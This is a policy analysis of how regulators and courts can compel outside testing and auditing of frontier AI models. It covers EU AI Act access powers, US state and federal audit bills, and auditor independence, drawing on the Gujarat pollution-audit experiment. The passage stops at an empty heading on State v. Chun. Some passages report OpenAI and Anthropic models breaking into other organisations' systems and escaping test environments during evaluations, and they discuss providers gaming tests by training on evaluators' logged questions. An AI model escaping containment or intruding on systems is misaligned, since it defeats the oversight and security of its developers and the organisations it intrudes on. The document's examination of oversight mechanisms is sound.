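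A warning from scientists can also prompt an investigation. The AI Office has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is its Lead Scientific Adviser. Under Article 90, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Office can investigate a systemic risk without an alert, but an alert would put pressure on it to act. According to Better Regulation, the panel can also ask the Commission to request information for the panel's work.

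Other outsiders have less influence. The AI Office's general complaints tool excludes the duties of general-purpose model providers, according to Help Net Security, so a biologist who got alarmingly good advice on viruses from the model could not use it. She could take her evidence to a member of the panel instead. Companies that build products on the model can complain formally, and the provider's engineers can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool. But nobody can compel the Office to run a test, because under Article 92 it "may" evaluate a model and does not have to.

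#### Corrective measures and fines

The Commission can act on what the testers find. Article 93 lets it require the provider to comply with its duties or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, the Commission can also order measures to reduce that risk. The provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. In the virus example, the provider might promise to filter biology questions more strictly and have the result tested again.

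Under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, ignores a request for information, answers one misleadingly, refuses access to the model or disobeys an order to correct a fault. The maximum fine is 3 percent of annual turnover, which would be $900 million for a company with $30 billion in revenue.

California could treat ES&S's refusal as sufficient reason to ban its machine. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider for refusing access, but the Act does not expressly allow it to take a model off the market for that reason alone. A very rich provider that badly wanted to avoid an inspection might prefer to pay the fine, though its customers in Europe would then have reason to think it was hiding something.

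### What the Commission's testers can demand

Article 92 mentions access through an application programming interface (API), the connection that customers' software uses to send questions to a model, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording left much open to dispute. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) settled much of it just before enforcement began. The European Commission adopted the regulation on 20 July, and it took effect on 10 August.

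To get access, the Commission must issue a decision specifying the technical means, the components, the conditions and the deadline. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and can include the source code, the model's weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's internal state while it is in use. The Commission can demand every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and the regulation does not cap access at that level.

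In the virus example, the testers might start with the ordinary API and find that the model refuses every question. They could then ask for a version without safety filters, as CAISI does under its voluntary agreements, or for the weights, so they could retrain the model to stop refusing. If the Commission could show that it needed this access to measure the risk, the provider would have to supply it.

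The regulation also covers some ways a provider could obstruct a test without refusing it. The provider may not impose technical or other limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can set minimum speeds, which would prevent a provider from supplying a connection that answers only ten questions an hour.

#### Logging

A provider normally logs how people use its model. It could find the Commission's questions in these logs and train the next version of the model to answer them well. The Commission can therefore require the provider to switch off any logging that could track the Commission's work, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

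Switching off the logs makes it harder for a provider to notice someone stealing the weights. A reasonable solution would be to keep recording the testers' activity but let only the Commission read the records until the evaluation is over. The regulation seems to permit this, since it allows the Commission to disable logging only to the extent necessary.

#### Independent experts

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. When it judges their independence, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider. It must also consider their contracts with any provider, including the one under test, over at least the previous 12 months. It must take into account their earlier evaluations for the Commission as well, perhaps because an expert who depends on the Commission for work might want to please it. Experts must declare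 their interests and stay independent throughout the appointment.

The Commission weighs these factors, and none of them automatically disqualifies anyone. For example, it would have to consider whether METR's computing credits from labs counted as shared resources, but it could still appoint METR. An automatic ban would be awkward because many of the people who know how to test frontier models have recently worked with the companies that build them.

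The Commission can choose experts through an open call, from a standing list, by public procurement, or directly from the scientific panel. The provider cannot choose the expert, but it can submit reasons why an expert is not independent or qualified. The Commission may dismiss the expert if those reasons are clearly right. This arrangement is sensible because the provider may know about a conflict of interest that the Commission has missed, but an objection alone does not stop the test.

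#### Deadlines and emergencies

The regulation gives no standard deadline for access, so the Commission sets one in each decision and can extend it if the provider asks in time and gives good reasons. This flexibility is useful for complicated tests, but it also makes it easier for a provider to stall. A provider could delay access by a month by arguing about computer security, then release a successor before the testers had finished. The regulation does not specify whether an access decision also covers the next version. European officials met this problem in their negotiations over Anthropic's Mythos.

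In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures without waiting for a test, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, and evidence that suggests at first sight that the provider has broken the Act. This condition is stricter than the one the US government had to meet when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, because the Commission needs an apparent breach of a published law.

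Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. It normally has five years from the breach to impose the fine. Each request for information or access restarts that period, up to a total of ten years.

### The first requests and the summer's break-ins

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, about three weeks after it gained its powers. It probably sent them on 24 August, the date Andreas Mätzler gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, and Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so he had a better chance of seeing the letters.

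The Office sent one set of requests about safety, asking how providers secured their models, used independent outside evaluators, and monitored models already on sale. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48 reported that Chinese companies were among the recipients.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Portuguese journalists in November that the Act requires the provider of a very capable model to have outside experts test it, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her claim goes further than the Act, since Article 55 requires the testing but does not require outsiders to do it. That commitment comes from the voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply. The code allows exceptions, for instance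 when a company has looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one.

The answers should still be useful. If a provider replies that an outside firm spent three days with its most powerful model, the AI Office will know not to put much trust in the results. All the companies had replied by early November, and the Office was studying the answers, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

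By then the Commission was also asking about the OpenAI and Anthropic models that had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

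On 6 November the Office sent the two companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models were responsible, and what the companies had changed since. Virkkunen said that both had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. If so, better questions will not help much, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed.

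The two companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information". It had therefore not begun an Article 92 evaluation of either company's models, and it had not announced one for any other model. Formal proceedings could end in a fine without anyone testing a model.

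An evaluation could measure how often the companies' current models try to escape a test environment, which the replies cannot show. Testers could put the models in a sealed copy of the summer's test environment, leave the same kind of hole in it, and count the attempts to get out. The copy would need a second barrier around it to contain any model that got through the hole.

#### Whether the Act covers a model under test

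OpenAI and Anthropic may have a legal defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told Euronews that this exemption covers the summer's tests. But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 partly supports that argument, because it requires providers to deal with systemic risks that arise from a model's development as well as from its sale and use.

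The Commission's argument is weaker for the unreleased OpenAI model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face than for models that were already on sale in Europe when the companies tested them. If the exemption covers unreleased models, the AI Office will have no clear right to test a dangerous model until its provider releases it. A court may have to decide, and until then a provider with an unreleased model has a plausible reason to refuse access.

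### Objections to compulsory access, and the safeguards

A provider can object that testers will see its trade secrets. Source code may show how a company trains its models more cheaply than its rivals do. The voting machine makers raised the same concern, and California dealt with it by giving the reviewers full access under a security plan while limiting what they published. Bishop and Wagner wrote their public reports so that attackers could not use them as a guide.

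The European rules are similar. Outside experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them. If proceedings follow, a company can mark its business secrets and supply a redacted version of each document. If the company does not justify a confidentiality claim when asked, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. These safeguards seem adequate for secrets in documents, since competition regulators have handled comparable material for decades.

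The weights are a harder problem, because a confidentiality agreement cannot recover a stolen copy. The regulation requires experts to maintain "appropriate security protocols" but sets no minimum standard, which is too loose for files that foreign intelligence services want. The Commission could avoid most of the danger by having its testers work on the provider's computers, so the weights never leave those machines. The regulation allows this, because access to the weights does not have to mean receiving a copy. The testers would then depend on the provider's machines, which would make control over the logs more important.

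The AI Office is also short of people. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who said the office had 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more in the 2027 budget. California used 42 researchers to examine three voting systems, which are far simpler than a frontier model, and the researchers still ran out of time.

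The Office can add outside experts, starting with the 60 on the scientific panel. It can also choose its cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that wants firm enforcement, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That seems right for evaluations, because the Office would learn more from one thorough test of a leading model than from a quick look at ten, and other providers would see what to expect.

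Pressure from Washington may be the largest obstacle. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could provoke him again. The procedural safeguards help a little, because a reasoned decision under a published rule is easier to defend than an informal demand. Evaluating a European or Chinese model as well would also weaken the charge that the Act targets American firms.

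But the regulation's safeguards don't help if the US government forbids a company to cooperate. In June, a US export control order on Anthropic's models cut off users in Europe too, as Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reported. A similar order could bar an American provider from opening its model to European officials. The Commission would then have no test of the model, though it could still fine the company or restrict the model in Europe.

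### Britain's position

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, has more experience with frontier models than the AI Office, but it apparently cannot compel companies to give it access. It works by agreement with them, which is why Anthropic could leave it without access to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. The government said in July 2024 that it would seek legislation covering the developers of the most powerful models.

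Some British regulators have compulsory powers over particular uses of software. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, for example, the communications regulator Ofcom can require an online service to demonstrate or test its algorithms while officials watch remotely. Ofcom could use this power to check whether a platform's recommendation system shows harmful videos to children. The power depends on the kind of service and its duties to users, so it would not let the AI Security Institute test an unreleased model for its ability to design a virus.

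## Mandatory audits by outside firms

A government with too few testers can require AI developers to hire outside ones. American law already requires public companies to pay an accounting firm to audit their books every year. In 2026 Illinois became the first state to apply this approach to frontier AI, and a bill in Congress would go further. Such audits cost taxpayers little and can start before the government has recruited its own experts. But the developer normally chooses the firm, and the firm may have to check only whether the developer kept its own promises.

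### Illinois SB 315

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. The version that passed the state Senate puts its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had more than $500 million in revenue, including affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year.

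From 2028, each of them must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it manages catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model might do so by giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

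The developer must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have proven competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

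Auditors get access to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer may require them to read the materials on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions are sensible for a file that explains how to get past a model's safeguards. But an auditor who couldn't freely take notes while reading thousands of pages of test records will have trouble defending a critical finding later.

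The auditor's report must cover whether the developer substantially complied, any material deviations and the reasons for them, the developer's internal controls, and the auditor's own methods and conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it explains the redactions. The developer decides, at least at first, how much of the audit the state sees, because the two offices can request the report but the act entitles them only to a redacted version.

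Only the attorney general can sue. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in less than an hour, so bad publicity would probably worry it more than the fine.

#### What the auditor checks

The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model's abilities are dangerous and how it uses third parties to assess the risks. The act sets no minimum standard for any of the ten.

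A developer might promise that an outside laboratory will spend six weeks testing each new model for its ability to help make a virus. If the laboratory gets only four, the auditor should report a deviation, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. But a developer that promises only to consult outside experts whenever it considers this useful could release a model that no outsider had tested and still pass its audit.

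A developer that promises less therefore runs less risk of a fine. It can also withdraw a promise that becomes inconvenient without anyone's permission, though it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Publication has some value because customers and journalists would notice if a company dropped its virus tests shortly before a release.

Legislators had a reason to rely on a framework instead of writing specific tests into the law. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) observes that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A test fixed by statute in 2026 might be useless by 2028. A framework can change as fast as the models do, but so far the law leaves those changes to the developer.

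### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, cover much the same companies as the Illinois law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), California's law protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to publish their frameworks and report serious incidents, while New York's requires similar disclosures and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

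Neither California nor New York requires an audit. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its defences against those risks. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise how much outside evaluators were involved. New York adopted nearly the same wording when it amended the RAISE Act in 2026. These provisions require only disclosure, so a developer that used no outside evaluators could meet the release requirement by saying so.

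California has twice come close to requiring audits. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers hire an auditor every year from 2026. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It borrowed many provisions from the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft would have subjected developers with revenue above $500 million to audits by "independent verification organisations" (IVOs) licensed by CAISI (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). A single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees,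 so Obernolte and Trahan split the draft up, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

They introduced the safety provisions separately on 23 July, with four co-sponsors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the power to license IVOs to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It also sorts developers by their revenue and their spending on AI development over the previous three years:

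| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | None required |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual compliance auditor |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Annual compliance auditor and a licensed IVO |

All three tiers apply only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A developer has to meet both the revenue and spending tests to move up a tier. A laboratory that spent $12 billion on a very powerful model and sold nothing would need neither an auditor nor an IVO. The Illinois law has the same gap because it also depends on revenue.

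#### Compliance audits for large developers

The annual audit closely resembles Illinois's. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own framework, under the same bans on financial interests and result-based pay. The developer publishes a redacted report within 30 days. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a year without an audit could cost the developer $365 million.

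The federal version improves on the Illinois one in two ways. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year, which would limit how little a developer could promise. The auditor would also have access to the developer's staff and "systems", not just its records, and so could at least ask to see the model run if a test result seemed doubtful.

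#### Licensed assessors for very large developers

An IVO would judge whether the company's framework is good enough, which the compliance auditor does not have to consider. The IVO would continuously assess the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, for models used internally as well as those on sale. It would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months, so the company could not negotiate over a draft before the government sees it.

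The company must give the IVO timely access to whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted records, staff and systems. The company can impose only narrow security rules, and the IVO must disclose any material limit on its access. Within 14 days of a report, the company must tell the IVO how it will make the recommended corrections. The IVO then has seven days to say whether it considers the plan adequate.

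The bill itself does not oblige the company to carry out the plan, though the Under Secretary's regulations could.

The standard the IVO must apply is also a problem. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose an assessor thinks a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives, so the model would pass if the assessor expected it to save 2,000 through better medicines. But today's tests can't measure a chance that small, and another assessor might reasonably put it at one in 1,000. The expected loss would then be 10,000 lives, and the same model would fail. A company choosing its IVO could look for one with optimistic assumptions.

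#### Imminent risks

If an IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the IVO makes that determination, not when it first sees an alarming result, so an assessor could delay the referral by putting off a conclusion.

The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, sale or internal use with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The company could get a hearing, but it could not go to court until the Secretary issued a final order, except to raise constitutional claims. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

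This procedure would become the only way federal officials could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been in force in June 2026, they could not have used export controls against Fable 5 on that ground, as they did, though they might have cited another. The procedure is much fairer to developers than 90 minutes' notice, but it does not guarantee better evidence, because the Secretary can issue a provisional order before anyone has completed a technical assessment.

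#### The override of state laws

States could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the sponsors had in mind laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States could still protect children, apply their general laws, regulate companies that use AI, and set terms for the AI they buy.

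The June draft had a broader override, covering state laws on how companies develop models, but it would have expired after three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July version is narrower but has no expiry date. It would expressly override state rules that make a developer give outsiders access to a model for evaluation, so a state could not require a real test of catastrophic risks instead of an audit.

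Illinois better addresses the complaint that companies will have to undergo two similar audits. Its emergency management agency can designate a federal law as equivalent if that law requires audits at least substantially as strict. A developer that follows the federal law then also complies with the state's. If Congress later weakened the federal audits, the agency would have to update its guidance, and developers would again have to meet the Illinois rules.

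### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published Anthropic's confidential bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would need no government licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

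Under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary acts first and a judge may review the order later, whereas under Anthropic's version the judge acts first. Anthropic's preference is understandable, since it had lost 18 days of sales to a government order that gave few reasons. A judge would also make it harder for an administration to punish a company it disliked. But the government would need good evidence before it could stop anything, and evidence of that kind about a model's abilities usually comes from testing it. Without a right to test the model, officials might go to court with little more than the company's own results.

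Dropping the licence requirement for evaluators has some merit, because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and a slow or hostile licensing office could leave developers with nobody to hire. But evaluators would then no longer risk losing a licence for approving a dangerous model.

### Where the laws require a test

None of these laws, nor the FRONTIER Act, expressly requires the outside assessor to run the model:

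| Law or bill | What the outside assessor must judge | Must the assessor test the model? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No assessor required | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No assessor required | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Whether the developer met the act's framework and disclosure rules, and followed its own framework | No |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Whether the developer followed its own framework | No |
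| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Whether the framework and safeguards reduce risk enough | Not expressly, but regulations or the IVO's approved plan could require it |

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to compelling independent testing. To get a licence, an IVO must submit a plan that lists its benchmarks, metrics and methods, and it can lose the licence if it seriously departs from that plan. If the plan includes trying to jailbreak every new model, the IVO has to do it. The Under Secretary must also set minimum requirements for assessments, which could include such tests or only interviews and a review of documents.

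The FRONTIER Act requires developers to have a framework that covers how they assess whether each model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they use a third party to assess the same thing. But the word "assess" is loose enough that a developer could argue it had assessed a new model by comparing its design with that of last year's model. Congress closed this loophole for major weapons in the law on operational tests.

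One more sentence in the statute would close this gap by counting an assessment only if an outside evaluator had run the version the developer planned to release, with and without its safeguards, on tasks the developer had not seen. The Under Secretary could choose the tasks and change them every year, so the statute would not have to set a fixed test.

Developers could still release a model without waiting for such a test. Illinois allows a developer to release a model eleven months before the next audit, and the FRONTIER Act does not make a very large developer wait for its IVO's opinion. But an IVO with permanent access could begin testing while the company was still training the model, so it would have longer than the 30 or 60 days that Gottheimer's bill would give the NSA.

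### Who picks and pays the assessor

Both Illinois and the FRONTIER Act prohibit the crudest conflicts of interest, such as an auditor owning shares in the developer or getting a bonus for a clean report. Neither prevents the developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year.

#### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes what happened when the researchers and the regulator changed the rules for some of the plants.

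Under the old rules, an implausible number of readings were just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from chimneys. Independent measurements showed that 59 percent did.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and ran for two years from 2009. The researchers picked about half the plants at random and changed their audits in several ways. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not choose its own. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed fee high enough to cover proper measurements. Separate teams repeated the readings at a random sample of plants soon after the audits. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures agreed with these "back-checks". The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

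Auditors under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit. Some auditors worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants that had not chosen them. The difference therefore came from the rules, not from better auditors.

The plants also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, a modest drop relative to the usual differences between plants. The worst polluters made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment as a general rule.

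The researchers introduced random assignment, the central fund and the back-checks together, so nobody can be sure how much each contributed to the improvement. A legislature that adopted only one of them for AI audits might see much less improvement.

#### Applying it to AI

The Illinois law resembles Gujarat's old system but also bans pay that depends on the audit's result. The ban removes one incentive to lie, but the auditor still depends on the client for next year's work. Illinois could fix this fairly cheaply because its emergency management agency already has to charge large developers for the cost of running the act. The agency could add the auditors' fees to that charge, pay the auditors itself and assign them from an approved list. The legislature would have to amend the clause that requires the developer to hire the auditor.

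Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer also picks and pays its IVO. The explicit bans on financial interests and result-based pay apply only to the less important compliance audit. For IVOs, the Under Secretary would write separate conflict-of-interest rules, which could be stricter or weaker than these bans. The Under Secretary would license an applicant only after finding that it had shown its independence from the AI industry. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission chooses the expert and the provider can only object.

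How auditors are selected matters more in AI than in Gujarat because the market is so small. If three IVOs served six very large developers, each would have two clients on average and would lose half its business if one left. Random assignment would remove the threat of dismissal, but it would work less smoothly than with hundreds of factories. If one IVO were much better than the others at biology, for example, a lottery could send it to the developer whose models need that skill least. As a reasonable compromise, the Under Secretary could check an IVO's skills, appoint it to a developer for a fixed three-year term, and then rotate. The developer could object to a conflict of interest but could not dismiss the IVO for a harsh report. The federal clearinghouse that Garcia and Siegel Singh proposed could make the assignments.

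The FRONTIER Act allows something like a back-check. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, and could ask a second IVO to do it. In Gujarat, back-checks were random and frequent, so every auditor had to expect one. The Under Secretary could do the same by repeating, say, one in five assessments, chosen at random.

An assessor's test results are much easier to check than its opinions. A second laboratory can give the same version of a model the same 500 questions and see whether the score is similar. It can't check in the same way whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks, because two honest assessors may disagree. A rule that required tests would therefore also make it easier to catch a dishonest assessor. Somebody would have to keep the tested version of the model, however. The FRONTIER Act does not expressly require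 this, although it makes developers and IVOs keep their reports and supporting materials for five years.

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had pointed out the fault and recommended an adequate remedy. This gives IVOs a good reason to put their doubts in writing. But the bill also protects them from lawsuits over catastrophes, except when wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury, so an assessor that is merely careless risks only its licence. Without some protection, few firms might take the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them.

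GAO would report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, and what threatens their independence from the AI industry. A report could reveal that one company provides most of an IVO's funding. But the bill gives GAO no new right to see an IVO's records, and GAO can only recommend a remedy.

### Who supports the audits

Mandatory audits have unusually broad support. According to Saxena, Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told a conference in September that large developers and safety advocates already backed third-party auditing. The main disagreement is over state laws.

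OpenAI and Anthropic took part in the negotiations over the Illinois bill. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls the company's approach "reverse federalism", meaning that states with matching laws could set a national standard before Congress acts. Rebecca Kern of The Capitol Forum, a news service, pointed out that a federal law based on these state laws would meet less resistance because the companies had helped shape them. Such a law would also be less likely to include anything the companies strongly dislike, such as a requirement to use an auditor they can't choose.

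In June Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests for the most powerful models, and not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The request went further than the Illinois audits because it called for tests. The override in the company's October draft was harder to reconcile with its request about state rules, which may be why the company agreed to rewrite the clause.

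Trade groups have been less supportive of state laws. TechNet, which represents technology companies, opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) wants a single national standard and estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on CCIA's assumptions about how fast companies would adopt AI. The estimate also covers AI laws of every kind, so it is of very little use for judging the cost of auditing a handful of frontier developers.

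Safety groups mostly like the federal audits and dislike the override. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its override would make it do more harm than good. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the July version but objected to the override and the lack of a route for whistleblowers. Auditors need whistleblowers, since an engineer may know about a failed test that the auditor didn't think to ask for. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants audits for all frontier developers, which would include laboratories with no revenue.

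### Where the federal bill stands

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee the day it was introduced. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December. But in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), people involved said that only the Senate bill from Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune had a chance before 2027.

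On 19 November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan published an outline of a revised version. It would no longer override state laws that are more protective than the federal one. It would also expand independent verification and let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, which would give an IVO's recommendations some force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, so it is unclear whether the expanded verification includes a required test of the model.

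Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a competing bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure that would also set a federal floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Until Congress passes one of these bills, the only audits required of American frontier developers under a law of this kind are Illinois's, which start in 2028.

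## Court orders that open software to outside experts

Drivers, newspapers and benefits applicants have no right to demand a test under the laws described so far, but in a lawsuit they can ask a judge to order one. A company that disobeys the order risks fines or losing its case.

### From a lawsuit to an inspection

An outsider first needs a court case. Anyone who sues must have suffered a definite injury, and GAO lost its suit against Cheney because it could not show one. In the invented fraud model example, an applicant who lost her benefits because the model flagged her could sue, but a neighbour who only thought the model unfair could not. A criminal defendant doesn't need to sue, because the state has already brought the case, and he can challenge any program whose output the prosecutors use against him.

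During discovery, before trial, each side must give the other the evidence it asks for. Mondaq's *Litigation Minute* explains that in federal civil cases this evidence must be relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. The federal rules also let a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" the other side's data and equipment, so discovery can go further than a congressional subpoena, which obtains only information that already exists. For example, the applicant's lawyers could ask to run invented applications through the model.

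The vendor will probably object, as California's voting-machine makers did, that its code is a trade secret. Judges usually respond with a protective order, which limits who may see the material, where, and for what purpose, and sets penalties for misuse. An expert then inspects the system under those terms and writes a report. The other side's lawyers can question the expert under oath.

### *State v. Chun*

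In New Jersey, drivers with at least 0.08 percent alcohol in their blood are guilty of drunk driving, regardless of how well they drove. In the 2000s most of the state's police measured this with the Alcotest 7110, a breath-testing machine made by Draeger. It analysed each breath with infrared light and with a fuel cell that reacts to alcohol. Twenty people charged in Middlesex County challenged its reliability, and the state's Supreme Court appointed a retired judge, Michael Patrick King, to hear the evidence.

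In February 2006 King ordered the state to hand over technical information, including the source code, and to lend the defence three machines, according to his report, reposted as *Alcotest breath machine* (2008). But Draeger was not a party to the case and refused to disclose the code under any circumstances. It also declined King's invitation to join the case and his offer of a protective order. King decided that he could count the refusal as evidence against the machine, but after four months of hearings he found the machine generally reliable, so the refusal did Draeger very little harm.

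Draeger came under the court's authority when it joined the case in March 2007, after King's report. The next month, the court let the defendants have the code analysed at their own expense. The order, the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Chun* (2007), gave an independent software firm 90 days to examine only whether the software reliably analysed, recorded and reported breath results. The two sides could not agree on a firm, so each hired its own.

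#### What the experts found

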